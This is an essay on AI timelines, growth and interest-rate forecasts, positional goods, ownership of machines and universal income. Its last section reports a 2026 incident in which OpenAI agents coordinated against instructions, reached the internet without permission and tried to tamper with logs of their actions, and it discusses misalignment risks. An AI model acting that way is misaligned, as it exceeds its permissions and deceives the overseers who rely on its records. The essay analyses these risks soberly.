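The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published some of the earliest dates. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though its median was later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Seven doublings from 16 hours in spring 2026 would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or a working year,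 in the second half of 2028. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller poll of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted in October 2026. More than a fifth of them thought AGI already existed.

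| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Machines could do every occupation | The same survey | 2098 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI passes the four Metaculus tests | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
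| AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | In three to five years |

Most of these dates are compatible because they refer to different achievements. The Metaculus system has to assemble a model car but does not have to be able to do anyone's job. The institute's AGI could replace an architect but might not be able to lay bricks. AI Impacts' definition covers bricklaying and nursing, so it is the most relevant to the price of a house. But its date is only for when such machines will be possible, and companies would still have to build enough of them.

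The samples differ too. AI Impacts finds its respondents through publications, so it probably reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. This may make its forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to choose a career in it.

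### Too early, then too late

Early experts expected human-level AI much too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good guessed that his ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978.

More recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute thinks its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

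The early forecasters were wrong about general competence and the later ones about a well-defined exam, so their errors do not cancel out to give a reliable date. AI may keep passing exams earlier than forecast while taking much longer to do whole jobs. Metaculus's two medians are 30 years apart, so at least one must also be badly wrong.

Some estimates have moved less. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013, before language models like today's existed. The median expert gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions by 2040 to 2050. That range includes 2042, the estimate from the latest AI Impacts survey, though the newer question sets a higher standard.

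### How fast the economy might grow

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), another Forecasting Research Institute project, contains the most detailed growth forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. About 3 per cent of invited experts completed it, and only two of the economists belonged to the group the researchers had picked for being well known.

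Respondents first forecast American growth based on everything they expected from AI. They then forecast it again under three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance.

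| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

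The median economist expects growth around 2050 to be slower than the 4 per cent average of 1951 to 1973, even if machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030. The same economists expect 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 per cent now, so they don't expect work to become optional for most people. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth is that new technology takes decades to spread, as electricity did. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

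O'Neill and colleagues think that growth forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. But in Karger and colleagues' survey, most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. Some of this may still be disagreement about AI itself, because AI that can do "most" tasks covers a wide range of capability. In Jones and Tonetti's model, whether growth explodes depends on whether all tasks are automated or only most of them.

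Few respondents ruled out much faster growth. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress, which gave a 10 per cent chance of growth above 8.4 per cent. Some AI experts went well above 10 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

### Tenfold in 19 years

By Binder's estimate, a wealthy American's living standards for everyone would take more than a tenfold rise in output. For world income to rise tenfold between 2026 and 2045, the yearly growth rate *g* must satisfy

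(1 + *g*)^19 = 10

so *g* is 10^(1/19) − 1, or about 13 per cent. The next table shows how far lower rates would get. It applies the survey's rates for 2045 to 2049 to the whole period from 2026, which is generous because most respondents expect growth to speed up later, if at all.

| Yearly growth | Whose forecast | Income in 2045 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists, all things considered | 1.6 times |
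| 3.5% | Economists, rapid AI progress | 1.9 times |
| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid AI progress | 2.7 times |
| 9.3% | AI experts' 90th percentile, rapid AI progress | 5.4 times |
| 12.9% | Needed for a tenfold rise | 10 times |

These forecasts cover the United States, while the tenfold rise is for the world. Poor countries can grow faster by adopting technology that others already have. Still, no large economy has kept up annual growth of 13 per cent for 19 years.

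The later growth speeds up, the faster it has to be to reach the same target by 2045. If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year until 2035, it would then have to grow by about 23 per cent a year. If it grew by 3 per cent until 2042, the AI Impacts median, it would then need about 84 per cent. That is slightly faster than doubling every 1.2 years, which is near the upper end of what Binder considers possible with known production methods. AI would therefore have to transform production well before it could do every task.

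*Plenty in basic goods* requires less than a wealthy American's standard of living. A fourfold rise in income by 2045 would require growth of 7.6 per cent a year, which is still above nearly all the medians and ranges in the survey. GDP is also an imperfect guide, since Baumol's cost disease could keep it growing slowly while food and manufactured goods became very cheap. The survey is good evidence that few experts expect a tenfold rise by 2045, but it doesn't measure what they expect to happen to the prices of basic goods.

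### What interest rates suggest

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed a market test in 2023, which they developed in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high if people expect rapid growth.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save now and a good reason to borrow. Musk's advice not to save for retirement follows the same logic. If many people acted on it, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the few remaining savers. The standard formula is

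real interest rate = ρ + γ × *g*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 13 per cent gives 14 per cent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish checked the link with data from many countries and found that long-term real rates do tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

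In 2025 the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of roughly 2.5 per cent, so bond investors evidently did not think 13 per cent growth was likely. But low rates don't rule out a modest chance of it. Suppose growth is 2 per cent for ten years and then either stays there or jumps to 13 per cent for the next 20. By the same formula, the 30-year rate would be 3.0 per cent if investors were sure of slow growth, 3.3 per cent if they gave fast growth a 10 per cent chance, and 5.0 per cent if they gave it an even chance. The slow-growth future largely determines a bond's price because the payout is worth most to people if they are still relatively poor when it arrives.

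A later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or considered extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or a post-scarcity economy, less likely. The sample of releases is small, though, and a release affects prices only if it differs from what investors expected, so a disappointing model could lower yields even if investors still expected a great deal from AI.

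There are several other reasons to read interest rates cautiously:

- Government borrowing, central banks and the construction of data centres also affect rates. The American 30-year real rate was about one percentage point higher in 2025 than at the start of 2023, and nobody can say how much of that came from AI.
- The formula treats everyone as one average person. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates even if total income is about to soar.
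- Expecting a catastrophe also gives people less reason to save. High rates would therefore not show whether investors expected plenty or disaster.
- Investors may simply not have thought about it. Anyone who knew better could bet on rising rates and would profit as soon as others came round, but that might take years, and few people can afford to wait so long on a losing bet.

Together, these objections make the test inconclusive about small probabilities, but it is still decent evidence that people with money at stake do not consider an economic explosion in the next two decades the most likely outcome.

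### If people slow AI down

The AI Impacts dates assume that science continues without serious disruption, and Grace (2022) stressed that all such estimates are conditional. Extrapolations of METR's time horizon similarly assume that companies will keep training better models. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 2050 should already allow for a deliberate slowdown, but its panel answered before the events of summer 2026 made a slowdown more plausible.

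In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Amodei called for slower development and Altman told his staff that he was open to it, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The summary quotes a Bloomberg Economics analyst who considers safety an increasingly immediate constraint on the most advanced models. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of another model.

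Political pressure has grown since then. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that AI companies' share prices fell sharply after the Democrats won the American midterm elections in November, with Nvidia down 9.3 per cent on the Thursday. Investors feared closer scrutiny of data centres. A bill introduced in June would stop new data centres being built until Congress passes safety laws, but it has not got past committee.

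Researchers may be changing their minds too. In the December 2024 survey, 34 per cent preferred slower AI development and another 34 per cent preferred it faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher, which could explain part of the change.

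Pauses of a few weeks hardly matter over 19 years, but a halt to new data centres could matter much more, though probably not at once. One banker told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep AI development on track through 2028, and that projects planned for later are at greater risk. A lasting slowdown would need rival companies and countries to agree, which an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

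The 2045 date leaves little room for delay. If 2042 is the right median estimate for when machines will be able to do every task, a four-year slowdown would move the median to 2046. Abundance could still come later, and a slowdown might even make it more likely if the extra time prevented a disaster.

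## Wants, land and ownership: would plenty reach everyone?

Even if AI development continues, robots build the factories and output rises tenfold, scarcity might not end, because people may want things that no factory can make, and a few owners may keep most of what the factories do make. The economist John Maynard Keynes considered people's wants in 1930, when Britain was in a slump and few of his readers expected to get richer.

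### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would by then be solved or nearly so if there were no major wars and not much population growth. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, the desires to feel superior to others. Absolute needs might soon be met, but relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. Keynes was therefore forecasting plenty in basic goods rather than full post-scarcity.

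He expected people to share the remaining work in weeks of about 15 hours, mainly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do. The table compares his forecasts with British figures from *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) and American figures from *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) and Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*.

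| | Around 1930 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, Britain | 1 | 4 to 8 | 5.15 in 2011 |
| Income per person, United States | 1 | 4 to 8 | 7.3 in 2022 |
| British men's paid work per year | 2,500 hours | 780 hours | 1,840 hours in 2011 |
| American working week | 47 hours | 15 hours | 38.5 hours in 2012 |

The income forecast has held up well, even though a world war followed and the world's population quadrupled. The forecast for working hours was far off. If pay kept up with income per person, a British man content with the average income of 1931 could have earned it in 2011 by working about seven hours a week, but hardly anyone worked so little.

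Benjamin Friedman thinks inequality is the main reason the American working week stopped shrinking. It fell from 69 hours in 1830 to just under 39 in 1970, then levelled off. Growth in the median family's income slowed at about the same time, from 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973 to 0.3 per cent a year between 1973 and 2012. Output per person kept rising, but most families did not get the extra income that was supposed to let them work less. Friedman also considers whether people work more because jobs have become more pleasant. The share of American workers on farms fell from nearly half in 1870 to about 1 per cent today, but this change was gradual, so it can't easily explain a sudden halt in the 1970s.

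Low pay can't be the whole explanation, because well-paid people no longer work the least. In 1974, highly educated British men did 36 minutes less paid work a day than the less educated, but by 2014 they did 13 minutes more, according to Crafts. The economist Richard Freeman suggests that this is because unequal pay rewards long hours. An extra hour at the office improves someone's chance of promotion, and the promotion is worth more when the gap in pay is large. He notes that employed Americans work about 30 per cent more hours than the French and Germans, whose countries are less unequal.

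Crafts partly vindicates Keynes by explaining that people took much of their extra free time in old age, and had to work fairly long weeks beforehand to save for it. A 20-year-old British man could expect less than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than 16 in 2011. Over the same period, the share of lifetime waking hours spent in paid work fell from 38.5 to 22.8 per cent. Crafts estimates that lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than Keynes's forecast implied given the life expectancy that experts foresaw in the 1930s. But men spent more of that time on housework, so leisure excluding housework rose by 42 per cent instead of the implied 57.

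These explanations are compatible, and others probably matter too, such as new products people wanted to buy. None of them means Keynes was wrong about absolute needs, but the record shows that people five times richer may feel almost as much pressure to earn.

### Ten houses by the sea

Some of the things people earn money for can't become more plentiful. *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch, introduced the idea of *positional goods*, which people value for rank or exclusiveness and which more production cannot give to everyone. *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, by Donald Hirsch, quotes the book's definition, which includes things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and things that crowding spoils. An original Rembrandt is scarce in an absolute sense, the job of company president is scarce because a company has only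 one, and an empty beach stops being empty when everyone goes there.

Suppose a hundred households want to rent ten seafront houses. Their yearly incomes run from $51,000 to $150,000 in steps of $1,000, and each would pay up to a fifth of its income. The ten richest households get the houses. The rent settles just above $28,000 a year, which is a fifth of the $140,000 earned by the richest household without one.

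If every income rises tenfold, the rent rises to $280,000 and the same ten households live by the sea. If food and furniture also became so cheap that households were willing to spend half their income on the house, the rent would be $700,000, or 25 times the original rent.

The result also depends on whose income rises. Suppose only the ten households earning $91,000 to $100,000 own shares in a robot company, and their incomes rise tenfold while other incomes stay the same. They would outbid everyone else for houses, and a household on $150,000 would lose its house even though its income had not fallen.

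Redistribution would change who lives by the sea without adding any houses there. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* likewise notes, in discussing Hirsch's argument, that sharing out the gains from growth does not remove these social limits. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a fixed supply but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from it. This criticism is fair if the other ninety households have good homes elsewhere. Positional goods are a decisive objection to full post-scarcity, but they do little to weaken the case for plenty in basic goods.

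Land is partly positional. People need somewhere to live, but they also compete to live near work, friends and good schools. Human attention is limited too. If a million admirers each wanted five minutes of conversation with a singer, she would need more than 14 years of 16-hour days to meet them all. A machine could imitate her, but some admirers would still want to meet her in person.

### Virtual beaches, new planets and changed desires

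In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits and machines can do practically every job better than people. Some scarcity would remain even there, because no amount of output can give everyone a higher status than everyone else, and some customers may insist on a human priest, athlete or craftsman. Bostrom's main concern, which is close to Keynes's, is what would give people's lives meaning if nothing needed doing.

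One answer that defenders of the strong thesis can give to the problem of positional goods is to supply virtual versions. A realistic simulation could give everyone a sea view at little cost, which would satisfy people who care only about the view. It would do less for those who want something exclusive. Players of the video game *Counter-Strike* have paid more than $100,000 for rare weapon designs. The publisher could copy these designs for everyone for nothing, but they would then no longer be rare, and rarity is much of what the buyers paid for.

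New places could also relieve crowding. Singularity Utopia, in *Scarcity Causes All Wars and Violence* (2012), expected people to print their own spaceships and fly to an "essentially infinite" supply of planets. Another post suggests creating a new universe for anyone who disagrees with everyone else about utopia. Even if this were physically possible, a distant planet would be a poor substitute for a home near one's grandchildren. Population growth could also use up the new room. If people can't travel faster than light, the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so it would be eight times as large after 2,000 years as after 1,000. A population that doubled every 50 years would grow about a millionfold in the second thousand years.

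The most radical answer is that people could change what they want. Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that advanced technology would let people reshape their own minds and perhaps remove a desire for status instead of trying to satisfy it. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News about Musk's forecasts, makes a more ordinary version of the argument. He calls contentment a skill people have to learn, and thinks money will matter as long as they compare themselves with others.

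Changing people's desires would reduce scarcity, since a resource is scarce only if people have competing uses for it. But everyone would have to agree to the change, or those who kept their ambitions would take what the others had given up. *The One God Hypothesis, a Post-Singularity Scenario* (Frohlich, 2014) describes people who can produce any feeling by rewiring their brains. They would no longer need anyone's company, but they would still need energy, so they might come to see other people only as competitors. Frohlich calls this speculation, but it shows that new desires could make people more dangerous to each other as well as easier to satisfy.

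### Who would own the machines?

The bidders for seafront houses have so far had incomes, but cheap machines could take away the wages most people live on. An employer has no reason to pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Suppose robots costing $2 an hour can replace workers who earn $30 an hour. Wages for that work would fall towards $2. If everything those workers bought also fell to a fifteenth of its price, they would be no worse off. But if they had spent $10 of every $30 on the land under their homes, and land did not get cheaper, they could no longer afford to live there.

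The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz set out a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land, machines that replace workers can leave the workers poorer in absolute terms while the resource's owners gain. Korinek and Stiglitz also explain that a government could prevent this by taxing the owners and compensating the workers, and a tax on land would not reduce the amount of land.

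Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that wealth would become very concentrated even without a shortage of land. In the past, machines needed workers, so an economy with more machines per worker usually paid higher wages. If machines could replace workers completely, this link would disappear and income would depend on what people owned. Rich families also tend to save more. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year on it, but one reinvests half of its earnings and the other a tenth. After 50 years, the first would be seven times as rich as the second, while a family that started with nothing would still have nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because owners can move their wealth abroad.

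Both arguments assume that machines can replace nearly all human work, which is uncertain. They also concern inequality more than poverty. In a very rich economy, even a tiny share of total income could buy plenty of food, clothing and medicine, but people would need some way to get that share. Many workers in rich countries own part of the corporate economy through their pensions, while a garment worker in Bangladesh may own no shares and would not receive a cheque from the American government.

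### Paying for a universal income

Rafizadeh expects governments or companies to pay everyone a dividend, because he thinks a society in which many people have no income could not last. He reports suggestions that payments could start at tens of thousands of dollars a year and, in the richest scenarios, approach $1 million a year per person by 2040, though he considers the amounts uncertain.

Paying $30,000 a year to each of about 342 million Americans would cost roughly $10 trillion a year. That is a third of American GDP and more than the federal government now spends in total. Paying each person $1 million a year would cost $342 trillion, about 11 times GDP. To produce that much by 2040, the economy would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, and the government would then have to hand out the economy's entire output.

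Creating new money, as Musk's argument about inflation seems to allow, would cover only a small part of the cost. If output grew by 10 per cent a year and money circulated at a constant speed, the government could increase the money supply at the same rate without raising prices. The American money supply is about $22 trillion, so this would pay for cheques of about $6,400 per person in the first year. Larger cheques would need taxes or borrowing, or would push up prices.

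Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, which would shrink if machines replaced workers. The government would have to tax profits, wealth or land instead. Taxing land has a particular advantage, because it would recover some of the extra income that households end up paying to landlords. If each of the hundred households in the seafront example received an extra $20,000, they could all bid $4,000 more for the same ten houses, and part of the money would go to the landlords.

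Governments could also own shares in the machines and pay out the returns. Alaska does something similar with a fund built on oil revenue. The fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years, but politicians have repeatedly cut the payment below what the original formula would have given. Kurzweil expects abundance to pay for a deeper safety net, according to a Cato Institute review of his latest book. A richer society could afford one, but its voters and leaders would still have to choose it.

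### Goods that cost nothing to copy

The blogger Singularity Utopia thought that plenty would not depend on such choices. The blogger saw basic income as a useful prelude, but believed real abundance would be so extreme that capitalists could delay it but not suppress it once it arrived. In a March 2015 post, the blogger wrote that any system that depends on good intentions "is lacking in abundance".

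Digital goods are a good test of this claim because, once someone has written a book or a program, another copy costs almost nothing. Publishers still charge for copies because copyright law lets them stop other people from selling or giving them away. In the United States and the European Union, copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so if a novelist dies in 2060, her books will stay under copyright until the end of 2130.

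The blogger's comparison with air overlooks the difference between being plentiful and being hard to withhold. Air is both, but a book or a program can be plentiful and still easy to withhold.

The same problem affects medicines, which are basic goods. When the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir went on sale in the United States in 2013, a 12-week course cost $84,000. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that manufacturing a course would cost $68 to $136. A patent kept competitors out. Patents normally last 20 years from application, so a company that applies for one in 2026 could keep cheap copies of its drug off the market until 2046.

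Patent law exists because a company that could charge no more than the cost of manufacture would have little reason to pay for research and trials. If AI made research very cheap, the case for long patents would weaken. People also give away valuable things. Singularity Utopia mentions free programs such as LibreOffice, and governments have negotiated much lower prices for sofosbuvir in poor countries. Low production costs make wide access easier, but people still have to permit it.

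AI itself may be the most important example. A trained model is a file that anyone with the right computers could copy and run. Some companies publish their models, while others keep their best ones on their own machines, partly to earn money and partly to prevent misuse. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024), in *The End of History?*, argue that once superintelligent AI has worked out what to produce and how, the main economic problem will be deciding whom to produce it for. They expect the answer to depend on who controls the AI.

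### Would the machines serve people?

Every plan for sharing the gains depends on the public still being able to influence the owners of the machines. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could remove this influence. Governments, companies and courts can restrain each other only while none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A ruler who could automate the army, the police and the tax office would need far fewer people to cooperate. Workers would also lose the leverage they get from striking if nobody needed their work.

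The strong thesis also assumes that very capable AI will do what any human wants. Sharma and colleagues cite Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If it is right, greater intelligence alone does not make a machine care about people. Kurzweil also takes this danger seriously. Besides deliberate misuse, his book discusses *outer misalignment*, in which programmers give an AI instructions that don't match what they want, and *inner misalignment*, in which the AI learns undesirable ways of reaching its goal.

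Chan and colleagues add that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice such problems. They cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had told about 1,200 agents to work separately, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is evidence that companies can't yet reliably keep their systems within set limits, but it doesn't show that more capable AI would turn against people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also speed up safety research, or might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does in general, which would give people more time to respond.

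One of Singularity Utopia's replies to such worries was that people are deliberately designing AI, while gorillas never designed humans, so an AI would understand and respect its creators. The blogger was right that today's AI can communicate with people easily, but an AI can understand an instruction without adopting the aim behind it. "Designing" also overstates how much control companies have, because they shape modern AI largely by training it and do not specify its aims line by line.

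Another post, *Defining Intelligence* (2015), calls progress towards utopia "the definition of intelligence", which almost rules out hostile superintelligence by definition. A machine that outwitted everyone and cared nothing for utopia would not count as highly intelligent in this sense, but it would be just as dangerous.

The blogger's main reply was that scarcity causes all conflict. In this view, wars are about land and its resources, and religion and ideology only unite one side against the other. The blogger attributed even psychopathy to scarcity, and concluded that an AI with unlimited resources would have no reason to harm anyone.

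Some evidence suggests that shortages cause conflict. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes how the psychologist Muzafer Sherif made two groups compete for limited food, which led to fights that the researchers had to break up. But the contests in Sherif's best-known experiment, at a boys' summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954, were also for a trophy and other prizes that only one team could win, no matter how much food there was.

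An AI could also have a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy. In one thought experiment, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. The case is extreme, and Singularity Utopia called it "utter gibberish", but it shows that scarcity depends on what the AI wants as well as on how much there is. Even if unlimited resources would make an AI peaceful, people would have to trust it with factories, mines and power stations before it could produce those resources, while land, chips and electricity were still worth fighting over.
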